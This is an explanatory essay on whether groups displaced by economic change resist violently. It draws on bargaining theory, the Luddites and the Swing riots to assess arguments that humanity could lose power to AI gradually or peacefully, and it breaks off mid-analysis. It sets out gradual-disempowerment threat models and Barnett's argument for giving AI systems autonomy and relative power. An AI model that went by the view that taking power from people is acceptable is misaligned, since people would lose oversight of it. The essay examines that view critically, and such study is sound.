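# Do displaced groups resist economic transitions violently, and what does the record imply for human disempowerment by AI?

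## What is the claim that past transitions were peaceful, and how can it be tested?

A displaced group is a set of people who lose income, status or political power because an economic or institutional change makes their role less needed. Handloom weavers became one when power looms spread, and so did Europe's landowners when industry overtook farming as the main source of wealth. Some displaced groups accepted their losses through bargaining, compensation, new occupations or ordinary politics, all of which count as accommodation. Others broke machines, killed officials or went to war.

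Several writers on artificial intelligence expect people to lose most of their economic and political power to AI systems. Some add that the loss need not be violent, or even unpleasant, because earlier ruling groups lost power peacefully and went on living well. That historical claim is harder to test than it seems.

### Losing power without a takeover

Older discussions of AI risk were mostly about a powerful system abruptly seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route, in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in each.

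According to the argument, these institutions currently serve people tolerably well partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions depend on people. Firms need workers, and the wages they pay come back to them as demand for things people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have a reason to keep the population healthy, schooled and fairly content. Culture needs people to make it and pass it on, which limits how far it can drift from what suits them. Nobody has seen a modern society without this dependence, so its importance is easy to overlook.

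AI makes institutions depend less on people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's deliberate control over those institutions then weakens too. People without wages have less to spend, and voters have less leverage when the state doesn't need their taxes or military service. Their co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, summarized the argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Losses in one area also spread to others, since whoever gains economic power can use it to change the law. No AI system has to disobey anyone for this to happen. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and so has less need to answer to the people it governs.

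Much depends on whether a loss is relative or absolute. A group suffers a relative loss when its share of wealth or power shrinks, and an absolute loss when its members have less or live worse. People could own a tiny fraction of a vast AI economy and still be richer than anyone today. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a large enough relative loss would become an absolute one, leaving people unable to secure basic necessities. A later version of their paper has this fear in its title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the main critiques, calls the economic part of the argument "unconvincing as stated". Critics reply that people could go on owning the capital and have AI systems invest it for them.

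### The aristocracy argument

A different response accepts that people may lose relative power and denies that this would be a disaster. Its fullest statement comes from Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. Matthew Barnett, who went on to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, repeated the argument in a comment of 30 January 2025 beneath Kulveit's forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It has four steps:

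1. Groups commonly lose relative power as a by-product of economic growth and new technology.
2. The landed aristocracy lost its dominance this way during the Industrial Revolution, and did so largely in peace.
3. Individual aristocrats did not have to become poorer. Many stayed rich, and some joined the industrialists.
4. People stand towards AI roughly as aristocrats stood towards industry, so they too could lose most of their relative power peacefully and live well.

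Barnett also draws a moral conclusion. Most people think the aristocracy's decline was good because everyone else gained, and AI systems may turn out to be beings whose interests count in the same way. That conclusion needs its own defence, but the historical claims can be checked separately.

The claim about growth is the safest of the four, because a group's share of wealth can shrink while its wealth grows, without anyone taking anything from it. Suppose the established owners capture 99 per cent of the wealth in each new generation of industry and newcomers capture 1 per cent. After *n* generations the original owners hold 0.99ⁿ of the total, or about half after 69 generations. If they capture only half each time, they hold about 3 per cent after five generations.

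The claim about peace is much weaker. Barnett took the analogy from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote more carefully that aristocracies lost their dominance violently in many countries and peacefully in many others. Readers of the analogy raised the French royal family, the Ottoman caliphs and the Qing dynasty as counterexamples, and one listed conquest, land reform, communism and fascism, alongside democracy, as the typical outcomes of industrialisation. Barnett grants that violence "occasionally erupted against members of the aristocracy", which is much milder than those readers' examples suggest.

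Defenders of the claim that past transitions were peaceful argue that aristocrats acted as individuals rather than as a class, so a landowner who could profit from a canal or a coal seam had little reason to fight industry for the sake of other landowners. This is plausible where landowners had such opportunities, but it gives no reason to expect peace from landowners who had none, or from a group whose members would all lose the same thing at the same time.

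On wealth, the British evidence mostly supports Barnett. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The British Aristocracy* says that individual landowners suffered little materially, and that around 1850 a few thousand families still owned most of Britain's farmland. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton used probate records, the official valuations of what people leave at death, and found that the hereditary peers' economic decline began only after the First World War. At least for the nineteenth century, this finding conflicts with Duvenaud's remark to Wiblin that the English aristocracy ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms".

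Even if all of this history were right, Barnett would need more support for extending it from aristocrats to humanity. In a reply to Barnett, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that wealth moved away from aristocrats because other people earned wages. AI systems that anyone can copy in any number would bid their own wages down to subsistence, so it is unclear how they would come to own much. This objection weakens the parallel, but it doesn't resolve worries about how wealth will be divided among people. In the thread under Kulveit's post, Ian Turner asked instead what people would have to trade once machines outdid them at nearly everything. Barnett answered that they would have property and could live on it under the protection of law, as retired people do. Turner then asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat.

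Turner's question also points to a difference in the history. The Macmillan chapter also records that landowners dominated the British Parliament for most of the nineteenth century, so the group cited as evidence that losing power is safe was still writing the laws during much of its decline. Duvenaud reads the same episode as a warning, because the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth.

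### Four questions inside one word

Barnett defines peaceful disempowerment as a decline in human dominance "without any major violence, catastrophe, or outright destruction of humanity". The definition further requires that AI systems not try to annihilate people, wholly subvert the legal and political process, or take all human wealth. Barnett's discussion of incentives also focuses on AI systems and what would make peace rational for them. The essay hardly discusses whether the people losing power would have reason to fight.

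Asking whether a transition was peaceful combines four questions: did the losing group use violence, did the gaining group, did the state, and did anyone die? The answers can differ within a single case. If soldiers fire on a crowd that has only smashed machines, the losers destroyed property and the state killed people, while the new factory owners may only have written to the magistrate. A revolutionary government may also execute a duke who never used violence, so a death does not show that the losing group resisted violently.

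The decline of kings, which Duvenaud uses as a companion example, complicates the claim further because a peaceful surrender can depend on earlier violence or on violence in a neighboring country. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was executed in 1649. James II lost the throne in 1688, and Louis XVI of France was guillotined in 1793. Later British monarchs gave up most of their remaining powers without a fight, but they knew what had happened to the kings who resisted, so their surrender is not an independent case of peace.

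For the losing group's own conduct, a scale of five levels is enough.

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Lawful politics | Votes, petitions, lawsuits, lobbying, legal marches |
| Strikes and disobedience | Refusal of work, taxes or service; blockades and occupations that do no damage |
| Property destruction | Machine-breaking, arson, sabotage |
| Killing | Assassinations, deadly riots, massacres short of war |
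| Civil war | Sustained fighting between organised forces for control of a state or territory |

The last three levels count as violent resistance, which is organised destruction of property or harm to people in order to stop, slow or reverse a loss. Harm to property and harm to people should still be reported separately, because a movement that breaks a thousand looms and kills nobody is different in kind from one that murders a mill owner. Assault without death ranks just below killing. The scale shows how far a group went, but not how many of its members went that far. A few hundred people can reach the fourth level while a million others sign petitions. The state and the winning side each need their own grade.

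### How the choice of cases can mislead

The displaced aristocrats who are easiest to find today are the ones who did well and still have their houses and family portraits. Families that lost everything left fewer traces, so judging the whole class by those who remain visible is survivorship bias.

One reader objected to Millidge's analogy, arguing that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich. That may be true of the heirs one can point to, but they may not be typical. England had only 168 peers in 1707, while eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three to four million nobles, many of them in Poland, Hungary and Spain. To avoid counting only the heirs who stayed rich, a study should list everyone who held the position before the change and follow all of them. Bond and Morton come closer to this than most, because they use the peerage's probate records rather than a selection of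 famous families. But peers were only the top of one country's landed class, and newly ennobled industrialists joined them over the period, so the average for peers may not show what happened to the old landed families.

A related mistake is to choose cases by their outcome. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990), a standard treatment of the problem in political science, gives an example from development economics. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had grown fast while tightly controlling their labour movements, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. They had not checked whether slow-growing countries repressed labour just as much.

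Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1, where unions were free, to 4, where they were illegal, wholly controlled or subject to severe violence, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth across a set of East Asian countries, but only 7 per cent across the developing world, where growth tended to be slightly slower in more repressive countries. She did not take this as proof that repression never matters, since other factors might be masking an effect. Her point was that nobody could have learned the answer from the fast growers alone. Her published article reports that the conclusions of all three well-known studies she re-examined changed once she chose cases without regard to outcome.

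A scholar who picks countries by region may believe the choice is neutral, but East Asia grew by 5.2 per cent a year on average while Africa grew by 1.0, so choosing the region amounted to choosing the outcome. Using Britain as the example in the aristocracy argument likewise selects for a peaceful outcome. Barnett treats the British case as part of a pattern, but the sociologist Michael Mann treats it as a paradox. In *The Industrial Revolution and old regime liberalism in Britain, 1760–1880*, Mann (2013) asks why the country that pioneered industry had no revolution in how power was distributed, and finds gradual reform "on the mainland, excluding Ireland". The transition can be described as peaceful only by leaving out Ireland, then a large part of the United Kingdom.

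Selecting only violent cases, such as the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, would be just as misleading, because it would suggest that old elites never give up power peacefully. Theda Skocpol built a famous theory on those three revolutions. Geddes credits her with also examining places that had no revolution, including Prussia and Japan, because only such comparisons can show whether the supposed causes were absent where revolution was absent.

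Warnings about selection bias can also be mistaken. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, observe that debates about it often stall over how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. Both problems arise here. Defining peace as the absence of civil war produces a different list of peaceful transitions than defining it as the absence of deaths. The comparison also changes if it covers all "groups facing the loss of their role", including weavers and clerks, rather than only "ruling classes facing industrialisation".

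### Two ways of getting at causes

Even in well-chosen cases, it is hard to tell what caused the violence. If riots broke out where machines arrived, the machines may have caused them, or employers may have bought machines in places where labour relations were already bad. Economists can't go back and assign the machines at random, so they look for natural experiments, which are real situations that resemble random assignment. Two methods for using them recur in research on displaced workers and voters.

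Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by some event with the change over the same period in a similar group that was not. The standard illustration is David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage, recounted in the Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021). In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared changes in employment at fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border, so that anything affecting both states, such as the condition of the economy, would cancel out. They found that the increase had not reduced employment.

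The same reasoning works for unrest. Take two invented counties. Machines reach the first, and riots there go from 3 a year to 10. No machines reach the second, and riots go from 1 to 4, because bread is dear everywhere. The estimated effect of the machines is

(10 − 3) − (4 − 1) = 4 riots a year.

The comparison assumes that without machines the first county would also have seen 3 more riots, even if the two counties started at different levels. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually defend the assumption by showing that the number of riots changed by similar amounts in both counties in earlier years.

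The other method, instrumental variables, uses a chance difference that pushed some people or places towards the supposed cause and affects the result in no other way. Joshua Angrist and Krueger used birthdays to study schooling. American pupils could leave school at a certain age, and since everyone born in the same year started together, those born early in the year could leave with less schooling. They did get less on average, and earned less as adults. Angrist and Krueger estimated from this that an extra year of school raises earnings by about 9 per cent, whereas a simple comparison of more and less educated men had given 7 per cent.

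Suppose a lottery gives half of all parishes a cheap licence to use a new machine. Of the parishes with a licence, 60% adopt the machine and 10% have riots. Of those without, 20% adopt it and 6% have riots. The licence therefore raised adoption by 40 percentage points and riots by 4. Dividing 4 by 40 gives 0.1, so adopting the machine raised the chance of a riot by ten percentage points. This figure is wrong if the licence also caused riots in some other way, for instance by making people angry about the lottery itself. Such lotteries are rare in history, so researchers rely on stand-ins such as soil, weather or distance, and critics of a given study usually ask whether the stand-in could have affected unrest other than through the machine.

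Angrist and Guido Imbens added that the estimate holds only for those whose behaviour the accident changed, which here means parishes that adopted the machine only because they had a licence. Parishes that would have adopted it without a licence, or would not have adopted it even with one, may have reacted quite differently.

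## Why would a losing group fight rather than give way?

Even the winner of a fight loses something. If both sides can guess roughly how a fight would end, they could agree on that division at the start and keep whatever the fighting would have destroyed. This makes it puzzling that anyone fights at all. Fearon made this argument about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and political scientists have since extended it to coups, revolutions and civil wars. Lake and Wan report in *Paradigm Shift* (2025) that widely used textbooks have replaced the older picture of states seeking victory with this view of war as failed bargaining.

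It is also puzzling that a displaced group would fight when both sides could settle. A mill owner who expects a riot could offer the weavers money, and weavers who expect the army to be sent against them could accept it. According to some theories of revolt, people who are losing their place are too angry to weigh the consequences, or fight only when somebody has organised them. Fearon's explanation is that they may weigh the consequences rationally and still fight because they can't trust any deal on offer.

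### Anger and opportunity

Ted Robert Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970) traced political violence to relative deprivation, the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. Gurr still defended the core of the idea in *Why Men Rebel Redux* (2011). Relative deprivation differs from relative loss. A landowner whose rents grow more slowly than a manufacturer's profits has suffered a relative loss, but feels deprived only if they believe they are entitled to rank first in the county. The encyclopedia article *Relative Deprivation* notes that, under this theory, even fairly privileged groups may rebel, so the theory suits groups that had a good position to lose.

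James Davies argued in a 1962 article that revolutions come when conditions improve for a long time and then turn sharply worse, because expectations keep rising after the improvement has stopped. Workers in a declining trade should therefore be more likely to revolt if the trade had prospered for a generation than if it had always been poor.

The main objection to explaining revolt by anger is that discontent is far more common than revolt. The explanation can also become circular, because a researcher who infers anger from a riot can never find a riot without anger. Aya (1979) dismissed much of this work as guesswork about revolutionary states of mind, and wanted scholars to study the balance of power between organised groups competing for control of the state. Charles Tilly had made the case for this approach a year earlier in *From Mobilization to Revolution*, which focused on whether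 aggrieved people had organisation, resources and an opportunity to act. On this view, a displaced group with a guild or a regiment behind it will resist, while an equally angry group scattered across farmhouses will not.

James Fearon and David Laitin similarly argued in a 2003 article on civil wars that poor, weak states and rough terrain predict war better than measures of ethnic or religious grievance do. If they are right, when a group revolts should depend more on how weak the government is than on how much the group has lost. But opportunity can't explain who wants to fight, or over what, and national poverty is ambiguous evidence because it may indicate a weak state, a miserable population, or both.

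In the 2011 essay, Gurr partly concedes the argument about organisation, accepting that most studies support Tilly on the immediate source of political action. Gurr also calls it a mistake to have suggested that people who react violently to injustice are non-rational. Gurr's remaining complaint, that Tilly never explained how grievances shape mobilisation, seems fair. So does the observation that government repression makes revolt harder but also gives people a new reason for it. Gurr adds that reforming governments are seldom targets of rebellion.

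### Staying at home, or leaving

Even a furious and well-connected group faces a problem that Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose that stopping a new machine is worth 100 to each of 10,000 workers, that joining a protest costs each participant 5, and that each additional participant raises the chance of success by one in 10,000. Joining then adds 100 to the workers' combined expected gain but only 0.01 to the participant's own, far less than the 5 it costs. Each worker does better to stay home and hope the others protest, and if they all reason this way, nobody protests.

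Olson predicts that large groups will fail to act in their common interest unless they can reward participants or punish absentees. Small groups do better because each member's share of the benefit is larger and everyone can see who is missing. By that reasoning, England's 168 peers should have defended themselves far more effectively than its hundreds of thousands of weavers.

Large crowds do riot, despite the prediction of inaction. People join because their neighbours are watching, or because they are too angry to weigh the consequences, and a theory that allows for such motives gives much less reason to expect inaction. The prediction is most defensible as a claim about what organisers have to overcome.

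Some models of revolution avoid Olson's free-rider problem by assuming that rebels can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who didn't take part. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) makes this assumption about poor people who seize the property of the rich. The assumption fits a group taking something new much better than a group defending what it has. If rioters force a county to give up power looms, the weavers who stayed at home keep their trade too. Displaced groups are usually defending what they have, so free-riding should be a bigger problem for them than for revolutionaries.

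Members of a declining group can also leave it. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) contrasts exit, meaning departure for something better, with voice, meaning protest from within. Good opportunities to leave should weaken protest, partly because the people most able to leave are often those who would have led it. The Swing riots of 1830, in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines, fit this prediction, since they were less common where other work was available. But in East Germany in 1989, mass emigration and mass protest grew together, and Hirschman later revised his argument to allow for this.

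### Rulers who can stop the change

Unlike weavers, a ruling class can forbid a new technology or deny it the railways, banks and schools it needs. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that rulers may do so because innovation often erodes the advantages that keep them in office. They may prefer a large share of a poor country to the risk of losing office in a rich one. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect. It is their explanation for behavior that economists once found odd, since a richer country has more to tax.

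Rulers are most likely to block industrialisation when they face little competition at present but would be in danger if society changed. Highly entrenched rulers can allow it because it won't dislodge them, and rulers who already face strong competition avoid blocking it because a stagnant economy would help their rivals. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2002 working paper of the same title adds that elites block more when they have more to lose by leaving office, and less when a foreign threat makes backwardness dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary held development back.

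With only five countries, a flexible theory can easily be made to fit in hindsight, and it is hard to judge how entrenched an aristocracy was except by what it did next. Arslanov (2016) accuses Acemoglu and Robinson of systematic bias in reading historical cases, although he is criticizing their broader work on institutions and growth. The theory is useful for studying displaced groups mainly because it considers peaceful obstruction. An aristocracy may never turn to violence because it has already spent decades protecting its position by other means.

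### A promise that nobody can enforce

When obstruction fails, Fearon's puzzle applies again to a declining group and its rising rival. Fearon gives two reasons they might fight. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to exaggerate it. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a fight even when both sides have full information and agree about who would win.

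Suppose the two sides contest a prize worth 1 in each period, such as the revenue of a province. The declining group would win a fight now with probability *p₁*, and a fight next period with a lower probability *p₂*. Whoever wins keeps the prize for good. A gain next period counts for only *d* times as much as the same gain today. With *d* = 0.9, a prize of 1 in every period has a total present value of 1/(1 − *d*) = 10. Fighting costs the group *c* = 1, once. The value of fighting now is therefore

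*p₁*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

The rising side would like to buy the group off. The most it can hand over today is the whole of today's prize, which is 1. It can promise generous payments afterwards as well, but once it is stronger it will pay only what the group could then win by force, since no court or sheriff can make it pay more. Peace is worth at most

1 + *d*[*p₂*/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

If the group's chance of winning today is 0.6, fighting is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Whether it fights depends on how far that chance is about to drop.

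| Chance of winning next period | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5 | 1.90 | Fight |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4.60 | Fight |
| 0.55 | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 0.58 | 5 | 5.32 | Peace |

The group fights if the fall is larger than about 0.056. In general, it fights when *p₁* − *d p₂* is greater than (1 − *d*) + *c*(1 − *d*)². This is Fearon's condition, rewritten from the declining side's point of view.

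Fearon stresses that the declining side in this model attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, not because it expects to be attacked later. Neither side is angry, greedy or mistaken. Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have gained by promising to restrain itself in the Balkans, but no one could have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon doubts that this reasoning caused the war by itself, but it made Germany's leaders more willing to take risks that other causes then turned into a war.

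### Why slow decline can pass without a fight

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that the same mechanism underlies several apparently different explanations of conflict, including those of surprise attacks and long civil wars. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. How fast a group loses power therefore matters as much as how much it loses.

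Suppose the group's chance of winning starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.02 each period. At first, the rising side must give the group 0.68 of the prize to prevent a fight. After 20 periods, the group's chance has fallen to 0.2. The same total drop led to war when it happened all at once, but now a share of 0.28 is enough to prevent one. After 25 periods, a fight is worth nothing to the group, and the rising side no longer has to give it anything. Slow decline can therefore take away all of a group's power without the group ever being able to do better by fighting.

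The payments that the group's first members and their successors receive have a present value of 5, exactly what a fight at the start was worth, so the first members aren't cheated either. But most of that value comes early, and whoever belongs to the group after the twenty-fifth period gets nothing.

A group's concessions can themselves cause its decline, as when it gives up land, offices or votes that it would have needed to resist the next demand. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this usually does not make bargaining break down. So long as each small concession weakens the loser only slightly, the stronger side can get what it wants through a series of small demands, and near the end the weaker side may prefer to "go out of business" without a fight. If small gains bring large advantages in a fight, the process continues until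 the weaker side is eliminated or nearly so. If they don't, it settles at a stable division. War becomes possible when a single concession would abruptly change each side's odds of winning. Fearon's example is territory beyond a mountain range or river, and for a ruling class the equivalent might be command of the army.

How slow a group's decline must be to avoid a fight depends on the assumptions. If the group is far more patient, with *d* = 0.99, the largest fall it will tolerate from 0.6 shrinks from 0.056 to about 0.004 a period, because a single payment of 1 and the one-off loss from fighting are both tiny beside the stream of prizes it stands to lose. Powell assumes instead that fighting permanently destroys part of the prize, which makes patient groups much harder to provoke. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, very patient groups fight only over a fall of more than 0.25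 in one period, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough to make them fight.

The behaviour of states gives some support to the emphasis on speed. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that governments have not treated the gradual shifts in power caused by economic growth as threats. States are an imperfect comparison for a class or a trade, though, because they have armies and their position may change more slowly.

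### Giving up power to make a promise believable

If the stronger side can't make a binding promise, it can instead hand over something it can't easily take back. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, and that European powers that acquired territory used to let their neighbours make compensating gains. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the spread of voting rights in the nineteenth century similarly.

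In their model a rich elite governs a poor majority, and the poor can threaten revolution only during periods of unrest. The elite can respond by taxing itself and paying the poor, but everyone knows that the payments will stop when the danger passes. With *d* = 0.9 again and a year's payment worth 1, a promise of payments whenever there is unrest is worth 1.9 to the poor if unrest comes on average in one year out of ten, and 8.2 if it comes in eight years out of ten. If a revolution is worth 5 to the poor, payments would prevent it where unrest is frequent but not where it is rare. Where it is rare, the elite has to give the poor the vote so that they can set the taxes themselves.

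A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because its constant pressure makes the elite's promises believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, with the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state. In Britain, redistribution did follow reform. The vote was extended in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) prominently cited this theory of institutional change in explaining why Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year's economics prize.

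Redistribution after reform doesn't prove that fear caused the reform. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three rival explanations: the elite's values changed, factions within the elite wanted new supporters, or the middle class drove the process. They think all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but that fear of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to the poor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* records the objection that most countries also had large demonstrations that led to no obvious reform. Those cases are consistent with the model if the demonstrations weren't threatening, but this defence is reasonable only if someone can measure the threat before knowing the result.

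If the theory is right, a ruling class that gives way peacefully may do so because other people are ready to fight. Such a case would be evidence that threats work, but weak evidence that a ruling class will give up power peacefully when nobody threatens it.

### Where the assumptions give way

The commitment model treats the declining group as a single person. Olson's argument suggests that a large group will often fail to fight even when it would gain from fighting. Powell shows that divisions within a group can also make fighting more likely, because leaders may gain from a fight that badly harms their followers.

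A displaced aristocracy or officer corps may fight even when most of its members would be comfortable under the new order, if its leaders would lose their standing in any settlement. Suppose a group has a 60 per cent chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 1. Fighting is worth 0.48 to the group, so it would do better to accept its opponent's offer of 0.6. But its leaders take 70 per cent of whatever the group gets if they stay in charge, and 30 per cent if a rival faction replaces them. They expect a 90 per cent chance of staying in charge after a victory and a 30 per cent chance after a compromise. The compromise is then worth about 0.25 to them and the fight about 0.32, so they fight.

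The group must also see its decline coming. Otherwise it will not fight while it is strongest, and may understand its position only when fighting is no longer worthwhile. A group can also overestimate its decline. If its chance of winning is about to slip from 0.6 to 0.58 but its members expect a collapse to 0.3, they will value peace at no more than 2.8 and fighting at 5, so they will fight. Expected losses can therefore matter more than actual ones, which makes Gurr's interest in perceptions relevant here too. Fearon adds that a side in apparent decline may fight to show that it is stronger than others believe.

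Whether a group fights also depends on its chance of winning. With the numbers used above, a group with less than a one-in-ten chance has nothing to gain from fighting, however fast it is declining. Many displaced workers have worse odds than that from the start if fighting means facing soldiers. Their leverage has usually come from withholding labour, and a machine that replaces their labour weakens that leverage.

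Finally, victory has to last. The model assumes that the victor keeps the prize for ever, which is roughly true of a state that conquers a province. But if workers destroy every machine in their county, cheaper goods made by machines in the next county will soon reach their market. If victory secures the prize for only three periods, fighting with a 0.6 chance of success is worth about 0.63. The rising side can then keep the peace by offering less than a single period's prize, however steeply the group's power is about to decline.

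## What did workers do when machines replaced them?

Thousands of English textile workers attacked machines in 1811, even though, by that reasoning, they had little to gain from violence. Farm labourers did the same on a larger scale in 1830. Several hundred thousand handloom weavers also lost their livelihood over these decades, but they relied mainly on petitions, strikes and campaigns for the vote.

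### The Luddites

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, a supposed Leicester apprentice who had smashed a stocking frame, the machine on which workers knitted hosiery. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes their first act, early in 1811, when knitters at Arnold in Nottinghamshire broke into workshops and removed the jack-wires, without which the frames were useless. They left the wires in local churches until the employers agreed to pay fair prices. The employers refused, and on the night of 11 March a crowd destroyed about 60 frames.

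The knitters attacked selectively. At Bulwell in November, they broke every wide frame in one hosier's house and left the standard frames alone. Employers used wide frames to make cheap, inferior stockings and to replace men with women at lower pay. According to *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005), at least 100 attacks in the Midlands destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 frames, or 4 per cent.

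In early 1812 the attacks spread north. Yorkshire's croppers, skilled men who sheared the surface of woollen cloth by hand, broke the shearing frames that did their job. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds attacked mills with steam-powered looms, and coal miners joined in although the looms did not threaten their work. These northern attacks were bloodier. Defenders killed five people at a factory in Middleton and two at Rawfolds mill. Croppers then murdered William Horsfall, a mill owner.

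The government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to fight the French in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. In 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. Frame-breaking in the Midlands still broke out again several times before it died out in early 1817.

Workers mostly stopped at destroying property, and the state did most of the killing. Horn counts two people killed by the Luddites and the rioters of 1830 combined, while the courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813 alone. The historian George Rudé examined more than 20 major English riots and demonstrations between 1736 and 1848 and found that crowds killed at most a dozen people, while courts hanged 118 and soldiers killed 630.

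### Were they fighting the machines?

When Midlands knitters broke stocking frames in 1811, the machine was about two centuries old, so they were not resisting a new invention. Hobsbawm argued in *The machine breakers* (1952) that much machine-breaking was "collective bargaining by riot". To get better wages or conditions, workers damaged whatever would hurt an employer most, such as a loom, a load of cloth or a haystack.

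In an 1814 letter, Nottingham's town clerk explained why knitters needed to break frames. One hosiery firm employed mainly knitters who owned their frames, and they could put pressure on it by stopping work. Most firms controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, so the clerk thought breaking the frames was the most effective weapon against those firms. Frame-breaking also avoided the free-rider problem that Olson described. A strike among poor people scattered over dozens of villages fails if enough of them keep working, but a few men with hammers could stop a whole village's work without everyone's agreement.

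Hobsbawm separated this from hostility to labour-saving machines, which was real but weaker than legend suggests. Even hostile workers could be selective, as when Lancashire crowds in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Employers' attitudes were mixed too, since small masters feared that bigger rivals with better machines would ruin them. Many of them must have known who was breaking frames in Nottinghamshire, but nobody denounced any Luddites.

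Later historians have mainly objected that this account is too general. Hobsbawm thought organised unions hardly existed in the trades that broke machines, but Adrian Randall's work on the Wiltshire cloth workers of 1802 shows a union-like organisation using strikes, threatening letters and arson together. Matthew Roberts, by contrast, found that neither unions nor appeals to the law played a central part in the Nottinghamshire villages. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* treats machine-breaking as a stage towards possible revolution. In the north, some Luddites went on to steal weapons, swear secret oaths and drill like soldiers, which is hard to describe as wage bargaining. Horn reports that most historians nevertheless think the British state was too effective and too repressive for a revolution to have broken out.

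The most famous machine-breakers are therefore mixed evidence on displacement. The croppers faced a machine that did their job, but the Midlands knitters faced employers who were using an old machine to cut pay, and they would probably have broken frames over a wage cut even without new technology. Joel Mokyr and two fellow economists argued in 2015 that historians had greatly exaggerated workers' fear of being replaced by machines, both in Luddism and in the riots of 1830. The evidence on 1830 is good enough to test their claim about those riots.

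### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husk. English farm labourers did it by hand with a flail during the winter, when there was little other work, and threshing provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. The machines needed few workers, who could be women and boys.

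In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on local authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Farmers received threatening letters, often signed "Swing", supposedly after the swinging part of the flail.

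Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, asked whether the machines caused the riots. Nobody had kept a register of threshing machines, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830. Advertisements for farms for sale or lease often listed the equipment, and manufacturers advertised the names of their customers. They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes and added machines mentioned in official farming surveys. They matched the machines to a list of riots compiled from court records and newspapers, covering 9,674 parishes.

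Riots broke out in 13.6 per cent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 per cent of parishes with one or more. After adjusting for population density, the share of farm workers, distance from the first riot and other differences, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 additional riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

That comparison could understate the machines' effect, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying them. It could also overstate the effect if some unrecorded feature of a parish encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable, like the licence lottery in the earlier example. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat. Britain's heavy clay soils held water and were hard to work, so farmers there grew less wheat and had less use for a machine. If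 clay affected riots only by keeping machines away, comparing clay parishes with others shows the machines' effect on riots.

A parish made up entirely of heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

0.218 / 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots per machine.

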